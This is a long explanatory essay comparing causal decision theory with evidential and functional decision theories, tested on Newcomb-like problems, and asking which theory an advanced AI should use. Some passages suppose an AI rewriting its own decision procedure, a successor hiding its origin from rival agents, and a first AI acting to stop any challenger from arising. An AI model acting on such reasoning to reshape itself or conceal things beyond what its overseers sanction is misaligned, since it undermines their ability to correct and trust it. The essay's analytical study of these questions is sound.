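# Causal decision theory as a decision procedure for advanced AI

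## How causal decision theory chooses, and why philosophers defend it

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that a rational agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect when comparing it with others. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s as an alternative to evidential decision theory (EDT), on which an agent should choose the act that would be the best news if she learned she had taken it. The two theories nearly always agree in everyday decisions. They disagree in Newcomb-like problems, where an act gives evidence about something it does not cause, such as a prediction of the act or the choice made by a copy of the agent.

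Developers can copy a computer program, run it in a simulation and inspect its workings, so a program might often face accurate predictors of its choices, which people rarely do. Whether an advanced AI should use CDT has therefore become a question for AI safety as well as philosophy.

### One formula, two probabilities

CDT and EDT are both theories of expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. These probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who doesn't study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely.

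EDT takes the weights from ordinary conditional probability. For an act A and the possible states of the world S:

EDT: value of A = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

Here P(S | A) is the probability of S given the information that the agent does A, and u is the utility of the outcome. CDT changes one term:

CDT: value of A = Σ P(S | do(A)) × u(A and S)

The notation do(A) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an intervention that brings about A. Both formulas use the same utilities, and in both cases the agent should pick the act with the highest total.

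*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) gives an example that shows how much the two probabilities can differ. Owning a Rolex is good evidence that you are rich, because mostly rich people buy them, but buying one makes you poorer. On a causal graph, which draws variables as nodes and direct causes as arrows, one arrow runs from your prior wealth to the purchase and another from the purchase to the money you have left. To evaluate an intervention, you set the purchase node to "yes", cut the arrows leading into it, and recompute everything downstream. All other variables keep the probabilities they had. The intervention therefore lowers your expected bank balance without changing the estimate of your prior wealth, whereas conditioning on the purchase would raise that estimate.

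Causal theorists have also formulated the theory in other ways. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper used the probability of the conditional "if I did A, then S would obtain". In 1981, David Lewis averaged each act's value over "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend on her present acts. These versions give the same recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold.

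### Newcomb's problem and its relatives

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent stands before two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box, and left it empty if he expected her to two-box. He has since gone away, and she knows all of this.

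For EDT, her choice is strong evidence about what the box contains:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

For CDT, the graph has an arrow from the agent's predisposition to her act and a separate path from her predisposition, through the prediction, to the box. Intervening on the act cuts the arrow from the predisposition, so the probability that the box is full stays at some value p whichever act she considers:

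- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory* that a CDT agent who understands her own reasoning will expect p to be close to zero and still take both boxes. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. CDT and EDT conflict even when the predictor is far from perfect, because with these sums EDT favours one-boxing as soon as the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%.

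The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem but no predictor. An agent and her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does, sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Lewis noted in 1979 that these are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. EDT recommends cooperating, because cooperation would be excellent evidence that the twin cooperates too. CDT recommends defecting, because the agent's choice has no effect on her twin's, so two CDT agents get $1,000 each.

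Although these cases seem to favor EDT, many philosophers reject it because of the smoking lesion. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion, and she values smoking at $1,000 and survival at $1,000,000. Under EDT she should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. But smoking is only a symptom of the lesion, so by abstaining she would give up a pleasure without preventing the cancer. Under CDT she should smoke, and almost everyone agrees with CDT in this case.

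Some evidential theorists reply that the agent can notice her own craving before she decides, and that once she has taken it into account, her choice gives her no further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that agents who follow versions of EDT with this repair do smoke, but they also two-box. In both problems, something outside the agent's control has settled whether she gets the large prize before she decides whether to accept a small sure one. Gibbard and Harper argued that a consistent agent must therefore accept the small prize in both or refuse it in both.

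### The case for taking both boxes

The main argument for two-boxing is dominance. The opaque box is either full or empty, and in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes a version of the story without the boxes, told by James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT. A rich psychologist stops you on Monday on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He adds that last Friday he deposited a million dollars in your account if he predicted that you would refuse. Refusing the bill now seems pointless, because it can't change what he deposited on Friday.

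Causal theorists think the argument holds even if the predictor never errs, because an agent who one-boxes and finds the million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both. Defenders have also looked for support beyond this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2022 argument by Bacon that only CDT maximises the expectation of actual value, and a 2024 argument by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

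Critics ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart. Causal theorists concede that one-boxers tend to leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. But Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce all answer that the predictor has arranged to reward irrationality. The two-boxer never had a million within reach, because her box was empty before she chose, and she did as well as anyone could with the options she faced.

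This reply relies on a distinction between a rational act and a profitable disposition. A causal theorist can agree that a disposition to one-box is profitable, and that someone who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate it while it can still influence the forecast. She may also agree that an agent who arrives without it prepared badly. But she denies that any of this makes one-boxing the rational act once the boxes are on the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a judgment of conditional rationality, which evaluates only what the agent does next, given the agent's circumstances, including any that the agent's own mistakes produced.

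Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems are rigged. Their example is a predictor who pays only agents who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. Nobody would adopt "alphabetical decision theory" just because it wins there. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because he responds only to his forecast of what the agent will do. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever her reasons. They call a problem fair when the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, and by this standard Newcomb's problem is fair. They admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. A game that punishes anyone who makes the choice a copy of one particular agent would make looks unfair to that agent, even though the outcome depends only on behaviour.

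They also deny that the dominance argument is neutral. Saying that two-boxing is better "either way" means imagining that the act changes while the prediction stays fixed, and whether to imagine it that way is the point in dispute. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator gives a different answer to the same sum. Their own proposal, functional decision theory (FDT), lets the prediction vary with the decision.

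This answers the charge that the game is rigged, but it does not by itself show that two-boxing is a mistake. The causal theorist can grant that the predictor rewards predicted acts and still point out that the agent can no longer affect the prediction. Being predictably a one-boxer was valuable on Friday, and the two camps disagree about whether the agent can still bring that about by one-boxing on Monday.

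Greene instead traces the disagreement to which experiment we should run. He proposes treating decision theory as an experimental science, in which we vary one thing, control for everything causally independent of it, and see how well people do. If the experiment varies the act, two-boxers get $1,000 more. If it varies the agent's decision theory, agents whose theories recommend one-boxing do far better, and the theory causes the difference because it influences the prediction. Greene prefers the second experiment and calls the theories that do well in it "success-first". His criterion does not favour EDT, because its followers also end up poor in a variant where both boxes are transparent. They would take both boxes even after seeing the million, and the predictor anticipates this.

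A causal theorist can accept both of Greene's experimental results, since she already agrees that agents disposed to one-box do better. His criterion persuades only someone who thinks that rationality belongs primarily to procedures and only derivatively to single acts. That view is contestable, but it is much more natural for anyone who builds an AI, because a designer selects the procedure.

A newer defence of CDT narrows the range of disputed cases. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes Newcomb set-ups that present-day technology could realise, in which the predictor uses statistical patterns and achieves moderate accuracy. He argues that in those cases it is clear on reflection that one should take both boxes. Near-perfect accuracy, however, would require the predictor to simulate the chooser's thoughts. An agent in that position cannot tell whether she is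 the original or the simulation, and if she is the simulation, her choice causes the box to be full or empty. CDT then recommends one-boxing too. Neal considers simulating a human being in this way far-fetched, but simulating software is much less so.

Philosophers lean towards two-boxing but have not settled on it. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who gave a view on Newcomb's problem accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 31% one-boxing, while most of the rest gave some other answer. A further 714 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Decision theorists favour two-boxing much more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown on the forum LessWrong, reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists chose two boxes and 21% chose one.

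### Betting on the laws of nature

A more recent line of criticism relies on the agent's beliefs about the past and the laws of nature instead of a predictor. Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* gives a simple example. Suzie must choose between two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false; Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is better whether or not P is true, and CDT recommends it. But in this case Suzie is certain to lose if she takes Bet 1 and certain to win if she takes Bet 2.

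Elga (2022), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, turned this kind of example into a general proof. Causal theorists want to accept two claims. The first is that if you care only about speaking the truth and are confident that some deterministic theory is true, you must answer "yes" when someone asks whether it is. The second is that if one option causally dominates the other, as two-boxing does, you must take it. Elga shows that causal theorists can't accept both if they evaluate each act by supposing that they perform it and averaging over what would then be the case.

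Suppose you are confident that a deterministic theory, D, is true, and you can either raise your hand or keep it down. In the *law bet*, raising your hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. You should raise your hand, because you are confident of D. In the *past bet*, let H be the proposition that the distant past was one that, given D, entails that you raise your hand. You get a large sum if H is true, whatever you do, and a small extra sum if you keep your hand down. This is Newcomb's problem with the past in the predictor's role, and CDT recommends keeping your hand down.

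We can assign a letter to the probability of each of the four combinations of D and H, under the supposition of each act. Two of these probabilities are zero, because D and H together rule out keeping the hand down, and D without H rules out raising it.

| Supposed act | D and H | H, not D | D, not H | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

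Raising your hand is the better choice in the law bet only if a is greater than d + f. Keeping it down is the better choice in the past bet, however small t is compared with m, only if a + b is no greater than d. Both conditions can hold only if b + f is less than zero, which is impossible because b and f are positive probabilities. Informally, an agent who supposes that she acts differently in a deterministic world must also suppose that either the past or the laws would be different, and each bet penalises her for a different choice.

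Fusco accepts the algebra but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. The table assumes that the agent evaluates both bets with probabilities derived from the same starting beliefs. But under CDT, deliberation can change those beliefs. As an agent becomes more confident that she will do something, she becomes more confident that an accurate predictor foresaw it, which changes the expected utility of her options. Philosophers call this decision dependence.

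Fusco illustrates it with a resident of Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay at home or ride a free bus to Secaucus. A good predictor has left her $10 in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go. She begins 75% confident that she will stay, and equally confident that he predicted she would. By CDT's formula, staying is then worth $7.50 and going $3.75, so she leans toward staying. This makes her more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and she stays. In a second problem, she starts with the same beliefs, but the predictor has put $20 in her bank account if he expected her to stay, and $5 awaits her in Secaucus regardless. Going is $5 better whatever he predicted, so she takes the bus, and on the way she becomes more confident that he expected her to go and that the $20 isn't there.

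The same can happen with Elga's bets. In the law bet, the agent may move towards raising her hand, becoming confident that H is true as she does. In the past bet, she may move towards keeping it down, becoming confident that H is false. An objection to CDT would have to show that nobody can make both choices from the same starting point. Elga's proof shows only that nobody can make both while calculating with a single probability function.

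Fusco agrees that the agent can't hold two sets of final beliefs if she faces both bets at once and one choice, whether to raise her hand, settles both. But the payoffs then add up, which makes the combined bet a new decision problem. If the law bet pays $2,000 and the extra sum in the past bet is $1,000, keeping the hand down no longer dominates, since raising it does better if D is true. CDT isn't already committed to either answer in the combined bet.

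The reply works as a defence against the charge of inconsistency, but it is less clear that it gives Elga everything he asked for. He asked whether you are *required* to affirm the theory you believe, and Fusco's version of CDT is permissive. It allows any act that looks at least as good as its rivals once the agent is nearly certain of doing it. Suppose an agent in the law bet is already convinced that she will keep her hand down. She thinks D predicted this, so with the past held fixed, raising her hand would mean that D was false and the bet lost. Keeping it down therefore appears to pass the test too, in which case she is permitted to bet against a theory she firmly believes.

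Other causal theorists give up more from the start. Joyce argues that if D is true, one of the two acts is physically impossible for the agent, though she doesn't know which. On this view, she faces a real decision only if D is false, and should consider only that possibility. Taken strictly, this implies that she should bet against D in the law bet, which amounts to answering "no" to Elga's first question. Sandgren and Williamson, in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, keep Lewis's framework for CDT but add the restriction that a rational agent gives no weight in deliberation to outcomes she believes involve a violation of the laws of nature.

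## The case against building an AI on causal decision theory

Philosophers mostly debate which acts are rational, whereas MIRI's researchers asked what a machine would have to compute to decide well in situations nobody had foreseen. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that testing alone can't answer this question. They cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used an evolutionary search to design circuits on real hardware. In a simulation, the search would have produced an oscillator, which generates a regular signal, but on the real hardware it produced a makeshift radio that used the tracks on the motherboard to amplify signals from nearby computers. A system smarter than its programmers could end up in many more situations that they had neither foreseen nor tested.

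MIRI therefore wanted to define a good decision before anyone built approximations to one. The definition would be a formal procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent within it, and identifies the agent's best available act. No computer could run the procedure, but engineers would know what their programs should approximate. MIRI also took strange thought experiments seriously because a definition of the best decision has to hold in edge cases too.

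MIRI staff later explained that the odd advice CDT and EDT give worried them mainly as a sign that nobody properly understood counterfactual reasoning. They compared building an advanced AI without that understanding to designing a rocket without a theory of gravity. They were less worried that someone would program CDT into an AI by mistake. Other alignment researchers doubted that the first powerful AI systems would be similar enough to MIRI's ideal reasoners for the results to apply.

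### Acts, copies and programmers

CDT evaluates an act by intervening on one node of a causal graph. An accurate description of a computer consists of transistors, with no single node for the act, so someone has to decide which transistor states make up "the act". Soares and Fallenstein think this could become very hard for an AI that spreads itself across several machines. Treating the act as a single node can also discard important information. For example, an act that takes more computation than others might overheat the processor, and a graph that leaves out the processor's parts might not show this.

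This is a gap in CDT as a specification, but it gives little reason to prefer a rival theory, because any theory that ranks acts needs a list of them. Soares and Fallenstein assume such a list when they describe their own alternative.

Their next objection applies even if we have a perfect causal graph. Two copies of a deterministic program must give the same output for the same input, although neither output causes the other. A CDT agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma ignores this connection, so it gives weight to impossible outcomes in which one copy cooperates and the other defects. The blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* makes the same argument for a general audience, but objects only to defecting against a copy. You should still defect against an ordinary opponent who uses CDT, because that opponent will certainly defect.

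The connection need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation pays each side 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If the programmers match the AI's choice 90% of the time, the average payoffs are:

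- Cooperating: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
- Defecting: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

With these payoffs, cooperators do better on average whenever the match rate is above 75%. CDT still recommends defecting, because it yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the programmers do.

This leads to the same deadlock as Newcomb's problem, since the AI can't change a forecast its programmers have already made. But the example shows how such a problem could arise in ordinary development work.

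### Blackmail and a coin worth a dollar

CDT's critics also argue that people could exploit an AI that uses it. In Soares and Fallenstein's *Counterfactual Blackmail* problem, an AI has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. He has also written a virus that would crash the market, costing him and the AI at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the AI can stop it only by wiring him $100 million. He is very averse to risk, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay.

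Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays $100 million because refusing would lose it $150 million or more. The researcher can see from the AI's code that it will pay, so he releases the virus. If the AI were the kind that refuses, he would not have released the virus, and the AI would have lost nothing.

Refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose he always targets an AI that would pay, and with probability e targets one that would refuse. If the virus costs exactly $150 million, the refuser's expected loss is e × $150 million, which is less than the $100 million the payer loses if e is below two-thirds.

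However, EDT has the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case with smaller sums and point out that an EDT agent would pay too. Under both theories, the agent takes the virus's release as given and chooses the best response to it. An agent that chose a policy in advance and stuck to it would refuse to pay.

Another of their examples is specific to CDT. Death can predict perfectly whether an agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and he will be waiting there. The agent is in Damascus, values survival at $1,000,000, and would have to pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. Under CDT, it should flee if it expects to stay and stay if it expects to flee. Joyce's solution is for the agent to settle into indifference between the two, which here means a 50.05% probability of staying. Each option then appears to be worth $499,500.

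Now suppose someone offers the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict the coin, so the agent has a 50% chance of survival if it follows the coin and none if it doesn't. But the CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so it already calculates as if it had about a 50% chance. It calculates that following the coin is also worth $500,500, so it turns down the only offer that could save it, even though it believes that it will die wherever it goes. I find this harder to explain away than the blackmail case, because here nobody is rewarding or punishing a disposition.

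### Why CDT recommends its own replacement

An intelligent system might notice and repair such weaknesses. If it can rewrite its own code, choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision to which CDT applies.

Suppose a CDT agent knows that someone is about to copy it and that it will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If it leaves its code alone, both will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself now so that it will cooperate, the copy will inherit the change, both will cooperate, and it will get 2. CDT recommends the rewrite because it causes the better result.

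Precommitment, or binding yourself to a later act, works the same way in Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that you should commit to one-boxing if you can do so before the prediction. He means a commitment that effectively turns your future self into an automaton. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calculates the benefit when both boxes are transparent. With a 99% accurate predictor, a CDT agent expects to win $11,000. If it can bind itself in advance to leave the $1,000 whenever it sees the million, it expects $990,010. The last $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor errs and the agent, seeing no million, takes the $1,000.

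A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors will want to stop using CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that CDT is not the correct theory of rational choice, since they expect an agent following the correct theory to want to keep following it. They add that precommitment requires foresight and can use up resources, whereas an agent that already acts the way it would have committed to act needs no special preparation.

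They also report that two causal theorists, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept the inconsistency. Burgess holds that you should commit yourself to one-boxing before the predictor has gathered his information, but that afterwards the rational act is to take both boxes. In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (2012), he compares this to the toxin puzzle, in which someone will pay you tonight if you sincerely intend to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow. You keep the money whether or not you drink the toxin, so you have a reason to form the intention but no reason to drink when tomorrow comes.

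I think this reply is coherent, and it protects CDT as a standard for judging single acts. But it doesn't give a designer any reason to build an AI that applies the standard at every moment. Under CDT, building an AI is itself an act to be judged by its consequences, and if the AI is going to meet predictors, the best one to build will sometimes act in ways that are irrational by CDT's standard. A causal theorist can therefore agree with MIRI that designers shouldn't build such an AI to follow CDT, while disagreeing about what rationality is.

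### What the replacement would be like

If CDT's chosen replacement were satisfactory, it wouldn't matter much that CDT itself is not. But a CDT agent would not turn itself into an FDT agent, which takes account of logical connections whenever they arose. It would adopt a procedure that people in this debate call Son-of-CDT. Soares and Fallenstein bring out the difference with a timeline:

1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
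2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. The copies play a prisoner's dilemma against each other.

At time 1, CDT recommends a rewrite that ensures cooperation, because the change will carry over to the copy. Suppose the agent misses that chance. At time 3 the twin already exists, and the agent can't alter the twin's code by changing its own. CDT therefore no longer recommends the rewrite, and both copies defect. Yet the twins are as alike as before, so if one rewrote itself to cooperate, the other would too.

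Son-of-CDT preserves this distinction permanently. An agent that adopts it at time t will always do whatever would have been best according to the causal calculation made at t. It cooperates with twins copied from it after t and defects against twins copied before. In the same way, it one-boxes if the predictor bases his forecast on its code as it stands after t, and two-boxes if he examined the code earlier. Anthony DiGiovanni makes the general point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game*. A CDT agent may commit to acting like an LDT agent where the commitment causally influences other people's predictions, but this doesn't mean it will act like one elsewhere. (LDT, or logical decision theory, is the family that includes FDT.)

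Soares and Fallenstein argue that an AI could still do badly after adopting Son-of-CDT early in its life, because anyone with its original source code could put it in a Newcomb-like problem that began before the change. In their *Retro Blackmail* problem, the virus and the sums are the same as before, but the researcher has stolen the AI's original code. The AI gets a chance to modify itself before he decides whether to release the virus. He predicts what it will do by working out what an agent with the original code would do with that chance.

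To a CDT agent, the obvious solution, a patch that makes it refuse to pay, seems to bring no benefit, because the agent treats the choice of the agent in the researcher's prediction as independent of its own. If the predicted agent adopts the patch, the researcher won't attack, and the real AI gains nothing by adopting it too. If the predicted agent doesn't adopt it, the researcher will attack, and the patch would turn a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million. If the AI is certain that the predicted agent will reject the patch, it would even pay $49 million to avoid having it installed.

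The argument shows that self-modification under CDT does not remove every weakness. How much the remaining weakness matters depends on whether an adversary could use an early version of an AI's code to predict how the mature AI will behave after all it has learned. Some people in the debate consider another possible loss far larger. They think that much of the value an AI could create lies in cooperating with similar agents in parts of a multiverse that it can never affect. An AI using son-of-CDT would have no reason to cooperate with them.

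### The exchange between Cohen and Yudkowsky

In a 2018 online discussion, Michael Cohen asked whether any of this should worry people who build AI. He said he agreed with MIRI on pretty much everything else, but he thought an aligned superintelligence, meaning one with the goals we want it to have, had a better than 99% chance of bringing about an "existential win" if it ran CDT. He accepted that it would soon replace itself with something else, and he was willing to trust its successor. If he was right, researchers could move from decision theory to other problems, such as how to give an AI goals that refer to the outside world.

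Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Suppose a CDT agent makes the proposal to an LDT agent that predictably refuses any offer below $9.99. The CDT agent can't change this policy now, and one cent is better than nothing, so it offers $9.99. Yudkowsky argued that an LDT agent could take nearly all the gains from trade in this way, even in dealings that benefit both sides.

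He still thought CDT might be good enough for a first AI, which he believed should carry out a limited task that stops the next, unaligned AI from destroying the world a few months later. CDT could plausibly suffice if the first AI reasoned only about things near it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent across all domains, and could not freely modify itself. He considered CDT unsuitable for more ambitious projects, but thought nobody should attempt those with a first AI.

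Cohen then asked whether an AI without these limits that existed before any rival could foresee the problem and make itself unexploitable in time. Yudkowsky said it could not, and that CDT agents and the agents they build "lose all the precommitment wars". The LDT agent can work out in advance what successor a CDT agent would build and decide to refuse low offers from that successor too. The CDT agent sees no connection between its choice of successor and the LDT agent's policy, so it takes the policy as given and builds a successor that accepts the bad deal.

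Cohen objected that "Son-of-CDT" doesn't pick out a definite class of agents. He argued that it can't mean every agent that arises after a CDT agent, because some humans have been causal decision theorists, and an LDT agent would then have to bully everyone. He asked whether an LDT AI would get one-cent offers because its human creator had a CDT ancestor. Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to converge on, and that it is as well defined as CDT. Cohen replied that it could be anything, depending on which adversaries the CDT agent expected. If LDT agents treated some kind of agent fairly, the CDT agent would build that kind.

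I think each of them is partly right. Soares and Fallenstein's rule for choosing the replacement is definite, but as Cohen says, the resulting program depends on the agent's beliefs about the world. Yudkowsky's argument is convincing if the successor would accept one cent, because the rival is then responding to how the successor behaves. It is much weaker if the successor would refuse bad offers as an LDT agent would. A rival that still bullied the successor would be punishing it for its origin, which makes the problem unfair by the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares use to defend Newcomb's predictor. The rival would also need to know that origin, and Linda Linsefors pointed out in the same discussion that a successor might hide its history or leave the LDT agent unsure of it.

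Cohen argued, independently of these points, that an unbounded first AI would gain a decisive advantage and prevent any challenger from ever coming into existence. A bounded AI would count as an existential win only if it could do the same, and once we know how to achieve that, a better decision theory adds nothing. This seems persuasive for a single AI far ahead of all others, but not if several developers reach similar capabilities at about the same time, because their systems would have to bargain with one another.

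Yudkowsky also thought that people who intend to build a limited CDT system should study LDT first, so that they know which kinds of thinking to restrict. He compared this to choosing between two sorting algorithms. He would trust a programmer who understood the more complicated algorithm but chose the simpler one because it was easier to debug. He would not trust a programmer who chose the simpler one because it was the best she could understand.

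### Would an AI correct its own decision theory?

A later discussion of the exchange asked why MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, thought humans had to solve decision theory in advance. The early plan was for a "seed AI" that would repeatedly improve itself, and its designers expected many of its original parts to be flawed. It seemed odd that the AI could replace all the other flawed parts but not its decision theory.

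Son-of-CDT suggests that an AI may reject a change it needs because it evaluates changes by its current theory. One participant concluded that decision theories are more like values than factual beliefs, and that intelligent agents needn't converge on the same one. CDT and EDT agents, for instance, would modify themselves into different kinds of agents. Another participant thought this went too far and compared decision theories to a reasoner's prior probabilities. Reasoners with different priors often converge as they gather evidence, but not if one of them initially gave the truth a probability of zero.

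Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, would ideally have the AI solve the problem by doing good philosophy, as human researchers try to, instead of consulting its existing theory. He mainly fears that it would do the philosophy badly, though he doesn't especially expect it to settle on CDT or Son-of-CDT. It might make a subtler mistake, such as simulating another agent for so long that that agent has an incentive to commit to accepting only a deal in its own favour.

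Yudkowsky had argued against this kind of delegation in 2012. He wrote that philosophical problems are hard because we don't know what procedure would produce the right answer, so we have no good reason to believe that a program we write will follow it. The participant who compared decision theories to values suggested a more cautious arrangement, but didn't claim it was especially promising. The AI would try to avoid acts that depend on a decision theory humans might reject on reflection, and would help them work out which theory they accept.

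## The proposed replacements and the objections to them

Some critics of CDT have tried to write down a better theory themselves rather than leave an AI to find one. Their main proposals are timeless, updateless and functional decision theory, which make up the LDT family. All three keep the rule that an agent should maximise expected utility, but change what the agent imagines varying when it compares its options.

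### Putting the computation on the graph

Timeless decision theory (TDT) starts from a gap in ordinary causal graphs, which Yudkowsky (2010) illustrates in *Timeless Decision Theory* with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both down to the transistors but haven't worked out the answer, and you learn that it is either 669,186 or 669,168. You would give each number a 50% chance of appearing on each screen but be almost certain that the screens will match.

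An ordinary causal graph can't represent the correlation between the two calculators' results. Neither calculator can signal to the other, and you have already observed everything about their physical state, so the graph treats the results as independent and gives each combination a 25% chance. Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of the abstract computation, with arrows to both screens. The node represents your uncertainty about what follows from things you already know, not a physical cause.

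The agent then treats its own decision as the output of such a computation. A TDT agent asks what the world would be like if the computation gave one output or another, assuming that every copy of the computation would give the same output. A CDT agent instead intervenes on its physical act. The TDT agent therefore cooperates with its twin, and it one-boxes if the predictor has modelled its reasoning.

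TDT still differs from EDT. Suppose a gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die; among everyone else, 8% of chewers and 11% of abstainers do. The gene influences which computation a person's brain runs, but it can't influence what that computation outputs, and the output can't influence the gene. A TDT agent therefore chews the gum.

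Yudkowsky also claims that only a TDT agent can test its predictions by trying the other option. If a CDT agent who expects to two-box takes one box out of curiosity, it will probably find a million dollars it had predicted would not be there. Causal theorists answer that the predictor would have foreseen the experiment, and that in a proper test some outside force, unknown to the predictor, would make the choice for the agent. This is the same disagreement as the one over Greene's two experiments, and neither test is neutral between the two theories.

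### Choosing a policy before looking

TDT lets the agent discard possibilities that its observations have ruled out. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives an example in which this is costly. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and you will never meet Omega again.

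Paying now gains you nothing. But before the toss, the two policies had these expected values:

- Paying on tails: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refusing on tails: $0

CDT and EDT agents refuse, although the LessWrong wiki's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. A TDT agent that has updated on seeing tails also refuses.

An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) doesn't update on its observations when it evaluates its options. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) describes an AI's decision algorithm as receiving all the AI's memories and sensory data as input and returning an output. In this model, the world is a program that calls the algorithm, perhaps in several places. The agent picks the output that gives the best results across the whole program, including the branches it knows it isn't in. In counterfactual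 mugging, one branch uses the agent's answer and the other uses Omega's prediction of that answer, so the agent pays.

This first version chose the best output for the input actually received. In February 2010 Wei Dai revised it to choose a complete policy, which assigns an output to every possible input. The difference matters when copies have to coordinate. Suppose two copies of an agent see the numbers 1 and 2 and win a prize only if they press different buttons. A policy of "left if 1, right if 2" wins for certain, but a copy that considers only its own input has no reason to prefer either button. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as:

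EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, M(f, E) is the probability of the world history E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The agent finds the best policy before it looks at its input, then follows that policy.

A UDT agent can still learn from experience, because its policy may prescribe different acts after different observations. In Wei Dai's example, balls are drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white. The best policy for predicting the next draw is to report the proportion of red balls left, which is the same answer an agent would reach by updating. UDT departs from ordinary updating only when what the agent would do after one observation affects what happens to it after another.

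### Subjunctive dependence

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the version that MIRI's researchers presented to philosophers. Yudkowsky and Soares first set it out in a long paper, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) then presented it in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Its central notion is subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function.

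Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, even if humans built one and aliens built the other on the far side of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence, since both results depend on the same mathematical function. They treat causal dependence as a special case of it. If a scribe copies down what a calculator shows, her note depends on the result both causally and subjunctively. But if both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, because one would still be pink if the other had been green.

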